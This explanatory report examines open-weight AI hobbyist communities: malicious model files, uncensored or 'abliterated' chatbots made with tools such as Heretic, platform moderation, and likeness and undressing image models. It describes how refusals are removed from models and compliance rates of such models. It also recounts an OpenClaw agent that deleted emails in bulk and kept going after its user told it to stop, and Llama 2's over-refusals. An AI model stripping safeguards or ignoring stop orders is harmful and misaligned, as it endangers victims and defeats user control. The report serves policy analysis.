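Professional researchers have sometimes objected more strongly than hobbyists. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on posts from a hateful section of 4chan and let it post there thousands of times without telling anyone. Hundreds of academics signed a letter condemning him. Their profession has ethical rules about experiments on people that hobby forums lack.

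Developers do some of the checking that the community doesn't. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could achieve, and concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below its threshold for high risk. Forum members could hardly repeat that test on every model they share, and wouldn't want to publish the results if they did.

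### Accidents at home

Most accidents that home users have are mundane. Willison (2026) quotes Gerganov, who says local models disappoint people who use them for coding because the request passes through a long chain of programs by different authors, and the result is very probably "still broken in some subtle way". A user who doesn't know this may blame the model, or trust an answer that a faulty set-up has garbled.

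Malicious files are more serious. Many early model files used pickle, a Python format that can contain code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. In February 2024 the security firm JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face containing harmful code, including one that gave a stranger control of the computer. That was about one in 5,000 of the roughly half a million models on the site, though the share of downloads affected may have differed because people don't pick models at random. Hugging Face had already developed a replacement format, safetensors, which holds only numbers. It is now the usual choice and, like factory-made rocket motors, protects people even if they have never read a warning.

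Add-on programs don't have that protection. In 2024 Matthew Van Andel, a Disney employee, downloaded a free AI image generator onto his home computer. According to the US Justice Department, a Californian named Ryan Kramer had hidden malware in it. Kramer used Van Andel's stored passwords to get into Disney's internal chat system, copied about 1.1 terabytes of data, and published Van Andel's bank and medical details when he didn't respond to threats. Disney fired Van Andel, and Kramer agreed to plead guilty in 2025.

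Agents that run at home can cause another kind of accident because they can act on their user's accounts. OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025, is a free program that runs on the user's own computer and can read email, send messages and run commands. The language model behind it often belongs to a company and runs elsewhere. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. This had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that the program had to condense its record of the conversation, and the instruction to wait was lost. OpenClaw began deleting emails in bulk and continued after Yue sent messages by phone telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to shut it down.

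That month the security firm Koi reported that 341 of the 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public library, nearly one in eight, were malicious. Many posed as cryptocurrency tools and stole passwords. OpenClaw responded by scanning new add-ons with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for known malware. Scanning should catch many malicious add-ons, but it would not have helped Yue, whose copy of the program contained no malware.

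## Language models with their refusals removed

Anyone with a chat model's weights can alter them so that the model refuses far fewer requests for things like help writing a virus or making a weapon. Hobbyists call the result an uncensored model, and many upload such models to Hugging Face labeled "uncensored" or "abliterated", which means much the same thing. DJI chose to remove its own no-fly limits, whereas other people remove the safeguards from open models whether or not the developer agrees.

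Members of r/LocalLLaMA mostly support the practice, so any restraint probably has to come from outside the forum.

### How many there are

The most detailed count is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 candidates dating from January 2024 to early March 2026 and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them, which rejected 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges.

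Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so the totals are approximate. Other studies found similar numbers, although each counted something different. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each) by searching for keywords. These included "roleplay", so some of the results were probably ordinary storytelling models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, labelled 1,218 models as uncensored, then trained software to recognise others by their links to these, such as a shared parent or shared training data. They identified 11,598 and checked 84 at random, all of which were uncensored.

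In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face carried such labels in July 2026. That is about 0.2% of the site's 3 million models.

The number of these models has grown quickly, as the table shows. The figures from the security firm ThreatDown rely on publishers' own labels, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

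| Period | New uncensored models a month | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to October 2025 | about 89 | 10a Labs, originals only |
| July 2025 | 75 | ThreatDown |
| November 2025 to early March 2026 | about 338 | 10a Labs, originals only |
| April 2026 | 822, the highest month | ThreatDown |

In November 2025 people began using Heretic, a free program by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann that removes refusals automatically. Until then, removing them took some expertise. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. The number of accounts that had ever published an original rose from about 640 to 1,055.

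Heretic surely caused much of this increase, but not all of it. In early 2026 it produced 54% of new originals, or about 180 of the 338 a month. People made the other 155 or so in other ways, well above the earlier 89. Some of Heretic's users would also have used an older method without it, so it probably accounts for fewer than 180 of the 250 extra models a month.

More models also don't necessarily mean more use. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for applications built on uncensored models. The number of new ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but the increase sped up in mid-2025, before Heretic appeared. 10a Labs links the increase to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models at home, because 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions and only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging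 Face. One uncensored family, Dolphin, powers 30% of the applications, largely because it is in Ollama's own library. The evidence is mostly timing, but developers plausibly use whatever is easiest to install.

### Three accounts and half the copies

Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The largest made 2,905 and takes requests on a public page with about 3,000 discussions. The third-largest converts models of every kind, and uncensored ones are a small part of its output. In Sokhansanj's data from September 2025, the top 20 accounts received nearly 86% of downloads.

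10a Labs argues that uncensored models are very hard to remove because people copy them. Each original has been copied 2.4 times on average, often to other accounts and formats, and deleting an original does not delete its copies. This is true of popular models, but copies are unevenly spread. One maker's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's average fewer than two. Many obscure models presumably have none, and deleting one of those might well remove it from the site.

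The same figures suggest that a website could have the most effect by acting against three accounts, which would remove about half the compressed copies. Acting against the 1,055 makers would be slow, and the 61% who have published only one model have little to lose. How long the effect lasted would depend on how quickly other people made new copies, and making them isn't very difficult.

This has partly happened already. The second-largest copying account, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says the models persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many of the 936 still have another copy. That number would be the best available evidence on whether removing such an account works.

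### Willing to answer, and able to

Sokhansanj tested 20 models labelled uncensored on 50 unsafe requests, about topics such as fraud, election disinformation and physical harm, and compared them with five ordinary models. The uncensored models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the uncensored models, from an earlier version of the study.) GPT-5 judged the answers, and it agreed with Sokhansanj's own judgement on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

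A compliance rate measures how often a model tries to help with a harmful request, not how useful its answer would be. Some uncensored models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion, although the smaller models presumably know less. A weak model that answers every harmful request may therefore be less dangerous than a strong one that answers half of them.

But the base models are getting stronger. Stokel-Walker cites a September 2026 test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. Anthropic sells closed models and so has an interest in such results, but they fit the general trend.

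Developers can limit what a model knows as well as what it is willing to say. For gpt-oss, OpenAI left dangerous material out of the training data, so removing the model's refusals doesn't restore the missing knowledge. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation, quotes Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago, who thinks this approach could leave a model too "naive" to notice when someone is using it for a bad purpose. That is a real drawback for a model with its refusals intact, but it hardly matters for an uncensored one, which would help anyway.

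### The makers' case

Eric Hartford, who makes the Dolphin models, gave an early version of the argument in a 2023 blog post called *Uncensored Models*. He argued that a company's training builds in one set of values, mostly American ones, and that people elsewhere may reasonably want others. He also argued that novelists need villains who say evil things, and that people should be able to decide what a program does on their own computer. Finally, he argued that hobbyists who want to give a model different rules would rather start with one that doesn't already have the company's.

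The makers also complain about over-refusal, meaning refusals of harmless requests. Meta's Llama 2 became notorious for refusing to explain how to kill a computer process, which means closing a program. This argument weakens as developers fix such mistakes, whereas the argument about ownership doesn't depend on how good the developer's judgement is.

Weidmann calls trained refusals "censorship" and tells Stokel-Walker that removing them turns a model into "an answering machine". According to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), he also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, but there isn't much evidence for that. By his own count, people had downloaded models made with Heretic 13 million times by May 2026, which seems far too many to be mostly research, even allowing for automated repeat downloads. In 10a Labs' data, general-purpose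 chatbots were the most common kind of application, at 37%. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%, and sexual role-play and storytelling about 6%. Most users seem to want an ordinary assistant that doesn't refuse their requests.

Security work is the strongest practical argument for these models, because defenders have to ask about attacks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the site's staff used a Chinese open model because, they said, the safeguards on American models got in the way of their defence. Nothing indicates that the Chinese model was uncensored. The episode is good evidence that defenders need capable models that will discuss attacks, but giving vetted defenders access to less restricted models could also meet that need without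 releasing those models to everyone.

### The critics' case

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate flaws, but objects to giving everybody access to the models. He calls the collection on Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He says determined criminals could remove the refusals themselves, but that free distribution on a mass scale goes further.

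Heretic has narrowed the gap that Woodward describes. Journalists at the Financial Times used it to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes on ordinary hardware. But most users evidently still prefer to download a model that somebody else has altered. By March 2026, only about a thousand accounts had published a model they had altered themselves, while downloads run into the millions. A ban on sharing altered models would therefore put at least a small obstacle in front of most users, though it would achieve little if everyone could remove the safeguards themselves.

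Catherine Flick, a professor who works on technology ethics, thinks the benefits aren't large enough to justify the risks, partly because makers lose control of a model once they release it. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research is the basis for the most popular way of removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He would like something between a model that the developer controls entirely and one with almost no limits. But anyone who downloads a partly restricted model can remove the remaining restrictions too.

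### What is known about harm

Good evidence shows that people could misuse these models. The safety group Alice tested a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 for the Financial Times, and the model answered a question about using chlorine gas against a crowd, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. Some of this text is harmful in itself, but the test doesn't establish whether the rest was correct or better than what a search engine would find.

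There is less evidence that people have misused these models. 10a Labs classified 411 of its 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, but this figure, the one most likely to be quoted, is weaker evidence than it looks. The definition covers hacking, fraud and malware, and also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could describe a good deal of adult fiction. GPT-5 did the classification, again with no human check. Security tools are especially hard to judge because a program for testing one's own network looks much like one for attacking somebody else's. The data include 257 cybersecurity tools and only nine dedicated malware generators.

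Most of these applications also seem to be little used. GitHub users can mark projects they like with a star, and the 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each. One "master hacker" chatbot has 201. An application's description is evidence of what its author intended, or wanted others to think they intended, but nobody has traced the 411 to actual victims.

Lin and colleagues provide more direct evidence of criminal use. They found uncensored models behind hundreds of malicious services, and criminals on underground forums sharing ways to build cheap substitutes for the chatbots that other criminals sell. Some offenders therefore do use these models, but how much more crime results is unknown, because they might otherwise have used a closed model with cleverly worded prompts or written the code themselves.

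No public count of crimes committed with uncensored models seems to exist, and making one would be hard because a model run on a private computer leaves no record with any company. The victim of a fake nude can at least see the picture, but the victim of a well-written scam email usually can't tell which program wrote it.

### Norms: the case of GPT-4chan

The clearest attempt to enforce a norm concerned GPT-4chan and came before most of these models existed. Yannic Kilcher built GPT-4chan on GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI that had no trained refusals to remove, and published it on Hugging Face. In 2022 he used it to run bots on 4chan that made about 15,000 posts in a day.

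Other researchers criticised Kilcher on the model's page. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, disapproved of the bots. The site restricted access to the model and then blocked downloads. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times, and copies remained available elsewhere. Kilcher called the project a prank and asked his critics for evidence that it had hurt anyone.

The academics' letter, which two Stanford professors organised, came out after Hugging Face had blocked the model, so it can't have caused the block, though the earlier criticism may have. The disapproval had a practical effect only because a website acted on it. The signatories mainly objected to the unannounced bots, and they admitted that the field had no settled norms for releasing models.

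The letter may have influenced researchers, but it clearly didn't discourage hobbyists, who have since published thousands of models that will answer any request. Most of these hobbyists use pseudonyms, and most publish only once, so protecting a professional reputation gives them no reason to hold back.

The people who make compressed copies are different because they depend on regular contact with users. If the largest copying account declined requests for models advertised for crime, its refusal would affect more than a third of all compressed copies. Such a norm would work at a bottleneck, as when a community laboratory refuses to host an experiment. There's no sign that the account has such a policy.

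### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but it doesn't treat removing a model's refusals as a violation in itself. The site therefore has to judge what a model is designed for, and the main evidence is usually the maker's own description.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another version without safeguards, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in its maker's tests. Users had to accept some conditions before downloading it. Other accounts were still openly advertising models for attacks. One model's makers said they had tested it by generating ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what a person types). Hugging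 Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

A removal like this mostly leads makers to choose their words more carefully. A maker who leaves "offensive" out of the name can publish much the same file, and the count of openly malicious models will fall without any change in what people can download. Removal might still be worthwhile, since somebody looking for a hacking tool is less likely to find one with a dull name. But there are no download figures for the removed model or its replacements, so this modest benefit is a guess.

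In *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), a study of how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai dealt with disputed uploads, Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale point out that an AI system can contain forbidden material, as a file does, and can also be an open-ended tool. Models are hard to moderate partly for this reason, since websites have long experience of removing files for their content but much less of judging what strangers will do with a tool.

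GitHub faces the same problem and has different rules. It bans material that directly supports ongoing attacks or malware campaigns, but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because the code has educational value and helps defenders. GitHub hosted Heretic under these rules.

One site's rules also cover only part of the supply. Ollama has its own library, and China's ModelScope is another large source, though Sokhansanj notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there. Companies that run models for paying customers offer few uncensored ones. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a popular service that gives access to many models through one account. Venice.ai is an exception. It paid Dolphin's creator to make an uncensored model for it. The community then made 73 copies of that model, so a commercial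 product became freely available alongside the hobbyists' work.

Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face could change how the site applies its policy. Governments and customers can put far more pressure on Nvidia than on Hugging Face, a smaller company that grew alongside the hobby, and Nvidia has more to lose from a scandal. But Nvidia also makes money when people run models, including uncensored ones. Stokel-Walker argues that the deal makes the question more pressing, but there is no evidence yet that it has changed what the site removes.

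### Meta's notice to Heretic

By late May 2026 Meta had sent a legal notice to the Heretic project, and the project had removed every Llama-based model from the accounts it controlled. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* summarises the project's Reddit announcement. The summary doesn't specify which licence terms the notice relied on, but Meta's conditions for its later Llama models forbid removing the models' safety measures.

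A licence changed what a hobbyist project published, apparently without a lawsuit. Heretic was conspicuous and had a named developer, which made it an easy target, as Defense Distributed was for New Jersey. The notice didn't reach the thousands of models that other people had made with the program. In response to the notice, the project also copied its code to Codeberg, a German site, and worked on ways to keep its models available without relying on any single host. These steps may have made the next notice harder to enforce.

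Not every developer can take Meta's approach, at least not on the same terms. Most of Alibaba's Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no condition about safety measures. Google told the Financial Times that people removing refusals was a known problem for all open models, and pointed to its testing before release. Weidmann says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

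### Fewer models, or different ones?

If the notice worked, uncensored Llama models should have become rarer relative to those it didn't cover, such as uncensored Qwen models. If hobbyists switched to Qwen instead, uncensored Qwen models should have increased by about as much as the Llama ones fell.

Nobody seems to have published that comparison, and 10a Labs' data end in March 2026, before anyone reported the notice. The data do show that Llama's share was already falling. Developers based 1% of new uncensored releases on Chinese models in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and the share then stayed between 43% and 51%. Sokhansanj found that Qwen's share of uncensored models roughly doubled, from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% after, while Gemma's rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. 10a Labs attributes the shift to Qwen's wide availability, since most prolific makers still used mainly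 Western models. A further fall in Llama's share after May 2026 would be weak evidence that the notice had an effect, unless the fall was much faster than before.

The notice's potential effect was also limited. Western model families account for 57% of uncensored models, and Llama for about 52% of those, or roughly 30% of the total. Even if every uncensored Llama model had vanished, about 70% of uncensored models would have remained, including just as many based on Qwen, and people who want a chatbot without refusals have little reason to care which company trained it.

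ThreatDown's monthly count peaked in April 2026, so publishing may have slowed around the time of the notice. A notice to one project is unlikely to have caused a general slowdown. Hobbyists tend to alter new models soon after release, so the count also depends on how many good ones companies have just published. The total still stayed high. ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with 22 million downloads in one 30-day period. Sokhansanj had found 43 million downloads over the site's whole history up to September 2025.

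Heretic's GitHub repository was archived in November 2026, so people can still read and copy the code but can't change it there. It isn't clear why it was archived, or whether anybody has taken over the work. The program still runs, but without maintenance it will gradually stop working on newly designed models. Because Heretic is free software with a copy in Germany, anyone with the skill can continue it under another name.

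## Image models of real people: Civitai, card payments and Hugging Face

The people harmed by faked photographs are easier to find than those harmed by uncensored chatbots, because the photographs show their faces. Hobbyists have trained tens of thousands of adapters, each of which makes an image model draw a particular real person, nearly always a woman. Most of the public ones were on one site, Civitai, until it deleted them in 2025 under pressure from payment firms. The deletion is the best test so far of whether threatening a website's income changes what AI hobbyists do.

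### A likeness from twenty photographs

Stable Diffusion, an image model released with open weights in 2022, starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce a picture that fits a written prompt. During training, software added noise to pictures, the model predicted the added noise, and the software adjusted the model's weights slightly to reduce its errors.

Training the model to depict one person works the same way on a tiny scale. The hobbyist collects photographs of the person, captions them with a name or an invented word, and trains a LoRA adapter on them. The model can already generate faces, skin and lighting in general, so the adapter only has to store what is distinctive about this face. A prompt containing that name or word then produces new pictures of the person, including in places they have never been.

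Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that some of the most popular adapters used about 200 photographs but that many makers reported needing only 20. According to one video tutorial, 24 GB of graphics memory, the amount on nbeerbower's gaming card, was enough to get a result in 15 minutes.

The photographs used to train a likeness adapter can be innocent, because the adapter supplies only the face. The model it is loaded into supplies the rest, including nudity if that model has learned to draw it. Checking an adapter's training pictures for sexual content would therefore miss much of the problem. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, makers had explicitly designed most of the likeness adapters it examined for use with pornographic image models.

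### What Civitai rewarded

Civitai opened in November 2022. Two years later it had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Civitai works more like a social network than Hugging Face does. Makers tag their models, post sample pictures, and collect downloads, upvotes and tips in Buzz, a site currency that cost $1 per 1,000. One of the tags was "Celebrity", so visitors could browse models of real people as a category.

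In October 2023 Civitai added bounties, which let users request a model of a certain style or a named person and offer Buzz for the best entry. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many of the first requests were for celebrities and influencers, and at least one was for a private person with no significant online presence.

Three research groups have measured this activity, including the two already mentioned. The third, Wagner and Cetinic (2025), collected data on 40 million images and 221,304 adapters from Civitai for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*.

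| Study | What the researchers counted | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues, first part | Civitai models tagged "Celebrity", to December 2024 | 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads | Relies on makers' own tags |
| Hawkins and colleagues, second part | 15,349 versions of two popular model families on Civitai and Hugging Face, labelled by hand | About 2,080 copy a real person, and 96% of those copy a woman | Leaves out models with few downloads |
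| Wagner and Cetinic | All adapters on Civitai, to January 2025 | About 15% copy a real person | Relies on Civitai's own marker for such models |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 4,847 paid requests, October 2023 to January 2025 | 323 ask for a real person, 289 of them women | Probably misses some explicit requests |

Fifteen per cent of 221,304 is about 33,000, close to the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues found by a different method, so the total is fairly reliable. The purpose of these models is harder to establish. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures and inferred purpose from the models' names, tags and descriptions. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models were also tagged "sexy", but makers had a reason to leave out such words because Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people.

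Ghosh and colleagues had a similar problem. They used GPT-4.1 to sort the requests, and because it refuses to process very explicit images, they gave it only the titles and descriptions of requests that Civitai had rated as adult. They found 24 adult requests for a real person. The other 299 requests for real people came with tamer sample images, but most paid requests on the site were for adapters, and an adapter requested with a clothed photograph can still generate nude images.

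Makers earned almost nothing. The "Celebrity" models had received about 1.5 million Buzz in tips in total, or $1,500, roughly 4 cents a model. Bounties paid $5 to $6 on average, and paid requests of every kind transferred about $27,000 in total, though some users also paid each other privately. Von Hippel's household innovators mostly weren't in it for money either. Here the reward was probably attention. A few people made a great many models. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, half had uploaded only one, while one account had uploaded 975.

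Uploads also jumped in August 2024 because the company Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open-weight base model that was easier to customise. By December people were uploading almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models a month, and 44% of that month's new Flux adapters on Civitai copied a real person.

### Rules without enforcement

Civitai had rules against sexual deepfakes (realistic fakes of identifiable people) throughout this period. The rules covered images displayed on the site but not adapters, so a maker who posted clothed samples could keep an adapter up regardless of what users generated with it at home. Gorwa and Veale's point that tools are harder to moderate than files applies here too.

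After press reports, the site also blocked certain prompts in its own image generator. 404 Media tested the filter for *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* and found that it blocked requests for nudes of Taylor Swift but still allowed sexual images of other celebrities. The filter had no effect on models that people had downloaded.

In August 2024 Civitai went further and banned bounties for real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that the requests continued. The site also had a notice for such bounties, which said that only work-safe images were allowed and explained how the person depicted could have the request removed. It appeared on 86% of the tamer requests but only 14 of the 24 adult ones (58%).

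Civitai enforced some of its rules. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors. Its failure to enforce its rules about adults was therefore probably due more to its priorities than to a lack of ability.

### May 2025

Early in May 2025, Civitai indicated that pressure from payment processors was forcing it to change its content rules. In response, some users began organising on the chat service Discord to copy models before they disappeared.

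On Monday 19 May, Civitai announced that it would stop taking credit cards on Friday 23 May because its card processor had cut it off. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* explains that users could no longer buy Buzz or start memberships by card after that. That Friday, Civitai announced a ban on all models of real people, sexual or not. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site blamed payment processors and, in part, new laws in the United States and Europe.

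Civitai gave makers short notice before removing their models. By July it had deleted at least 50,000, according to Wagner and Cetinic, who gave their list to the reporter of 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That number is plausible, since about 34,000 models at the end of 2024 plus 2,400 a month gives about 46,000 by the end of May.

Civitai had already lost card payments when it announced the ban, so a payment firm's threat to cut them off doesn't quite explain the decision. The site may have wanted to win card payments back, or to reassure whichever payment firms it had left.

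Payment firms also weren't the only source of pressure on Civitai. 404 Media had been reporting on the site since 2023. Hawkins and colleagues released their study on 7 May (Oxford Internet Institute, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, 2025), two weeks before the ban. The new laws arrived at about the same time. Civitai also had an obvious reason to tell its angry users that someone else had forced the decision.

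Still, earlier press coverage had led only to a patchy filter, and the August 2024 rule had not ended the bounties. Civitai turned to mass deletion only when its income was at stake. This is fairly good evidence that the payment firms mattered, but the new laws came at nearly the same time, so the two effects can't be separated.

Any influence the payment firms had on hobbyists came through the website's ban, which was blunt. The deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might have used for satire. A card processor has no duty to distinguish satire from abuse or to hear an appeal.

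### What fell, what moved and what stayed

The ban clearly reduced what people could find on Civitai. It's less clear how much it reduced the overall supply, because users on Discord had been reuploading the deleted models. In mid-July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Hundreds of people were still in the Discord group, and some had shared a program for uploading models in batches.

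Hugging Face had hosted few such models before. In December 2024 Hawkins and colleagues found 197 likeness models among the 5,158 they examined there, or 4%, compared with 18% on Civitai. Their search would have missed models whose names didn't mention Stable Diffusion or Flux, but that can't explain a rise from about 200 to more than 5,000, so nearly all of the increase must be displacement.

The uploaders hid the copies under names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity didn't find them. A separate website matched each deleted model to its new address, but many former Civitai visitors presumably didn't know that website existed.

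The 5,000 copies were 10% of the 50,000 models, but there are two reasons to think that displacement was larger than this suggests. First, the copying was still going on, and nobody had searched every other site. Second, downloads were heavily concentrated. The 100 most popular "Celebrity" models, 0.3% of the total, had about 10% of the downloads. If the archivists saved the popular models first, their copies could have met much more than 10% of the demand. Hugging Face counts downloads, so a total for the copies would have helped to answer this, but none seems to have been published.

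People also kept the models they had already downloaded, and the ban did not affect the tools for making new ones. Someone who knows how can replace a deleted adapter in an evening. Some people seem to have moved out of public view. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* links the growing legal risk of sharing such images to users learning to make their own in private.

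But most users didn't make models. There were nearly 15 million downloads and only 2,804 uploading accounts, or more than 5,000 downloads per uploader. Even if the typical user downloaded dozens of models, people who only downloaded must have greatly outnumbered those who could train an adapter. The ban left downloaders with a smaller, hidden catalogue in place of a large, searchable one. It probably made these models considerably harder for them to get, but did little to stop people who could train their own.

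None of this measures the number of victims. Counting the new fake images that appeared before and after May 2025 on the sites where people post them would come closer.

### Hugging Face's reaction in 2025

Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions about the copies. 404 Media saw nothing in Hugging Face's content policy that explicitly banned likeness models, but Transformer thought the pornographic ones plainly violated it. Transformer's examples included a model for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager in the samples.

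More than a week after the first report, the models were still up. A Hugging Face spokeswoman told Transformer that the company was always working to identify such content and invited people to report it. Transformer sent a list of addresses. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some of them, but not all, and it hadn't banned the accounts behind them.

Those accounts were the obvious place to act, since a few users seem to have uploaded much of the archive, the same bottleneck as with compressed copies of uncensored language models. Hugging Face could also have searched for the copies automatically. Wagner and Cetinic's list included a digital fingerprint for every deleted model, and an exact copy has the same fingerprint whatever its uploader calls it. Uploaders could have avoided detection by changing each file slightly, but they would have had to do this for thousands of files.

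Card firms have much less reason to threaten Hugging Face, which presumably earns little from people who want sexual images. The pressure from card firms that had worked on Civitai therefore stopped working once the models moved to Hugging Face, and for a year public embarrassment was the main remaining restraint. In July 2026 a researcher told WIRED that dozens of models on Hugging Face still named real people.

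### One photograph instead of twenty

By then likeness adapters mattered less, because newer image-editing models can alter a single photograph with no training. Many of these models run in Hugging Face Spaces, small apps that anyone can use for free in a web browser. In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published a three-part audit of these apps in *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026).

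First, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories and had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output for explicit content, and none checked what users asked for or uploaded.

Then they tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a plain six-word request to make her topless. Seven of the top nine complied. Stan notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request (*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, 2026).

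Finally, they built their own image-editing Spaces, which returned only an error message, and recorded what people asked for. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages.

| Requests to the decoy Spaces | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual requests | 73% of all requests | 790 |
| Requests to undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
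| Requests that targeted a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women made up 95% of the people users wanted to undress or sexualise. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person. Civitai's public adapters, by contrast, were mostly of celebrities, since few strangers would download a model of somebody's classmate. With an editing model, nobody has to make or download an adapter for each target, so users can target anyone they have a photograph of. Banning likeness adapters does not prevent this.

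Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% figure a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual use. But visitors to such Spaces are not typical of people who edit pictures, since those who want to remove a background can use Gemini, while those whom Gemini has refused have to look elsewhere. Someone who got an error message may also have reworded the request and tried again, which would count twice. To protect privacy, the researchers didn't record who sent each request, so the number of people behind the 1,081 requests is unknown. They also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

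Language models did most of the classifying, with manual checks on only some of the requests. The code review could have missed safeguards built into a model, although the test of the top nine suggests that these are rare. Despite these doubts, it is hard to dismiss the central finding that the most prominent tools had almost no safeguards and that users tried to exploit this in hundreds of requests in one week.

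Hugging Face didn't answer WIRED's questions about moderation, though some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after the magazine contacted the company. Two days after the audit came out, Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. In her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), she refers to reports that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers use. The company had also reportedly said that it wasn't technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole site.

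Bouchaud told WIRED that the company could easily filter what goes in and out. Both may be overstating their case. The 1.5 million Spaces run code by different authors, so a single filter for all of them would be difficult to build. But Hugging Face doesn't need one to deal with the most popular image editors. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. Running something like it on the few hundred most-used Spaces would cover much of the traffic.

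A Space also runs on Hugging Face's own computers, so the company can switch it off for everyone. People could still download the underlying model and run it at home, but that takes better hardware and more effort than opening a web page.

Hassan asked Hugging Face to say by 20 August how many Spaces could make such images, how many it had removed, what review took place before a Space went public, and how a victim could report one. If the company replied, its answers don't seem to be public. They would be valuable because outsiders can count the tools, but only the company knows how often it has acted against them.

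### What makers feel responsible for

People who build image models have their own ideas about right and wrong, which come mostly from other makers. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026), in *Policy or Community?*, interviewed 19 Americans who make and share such models, 17 of them as a hobby alongside a job or studies. Seventeen of the 19 relied heavily on a community, usually on Discord, for help with training and feedback on early versions.

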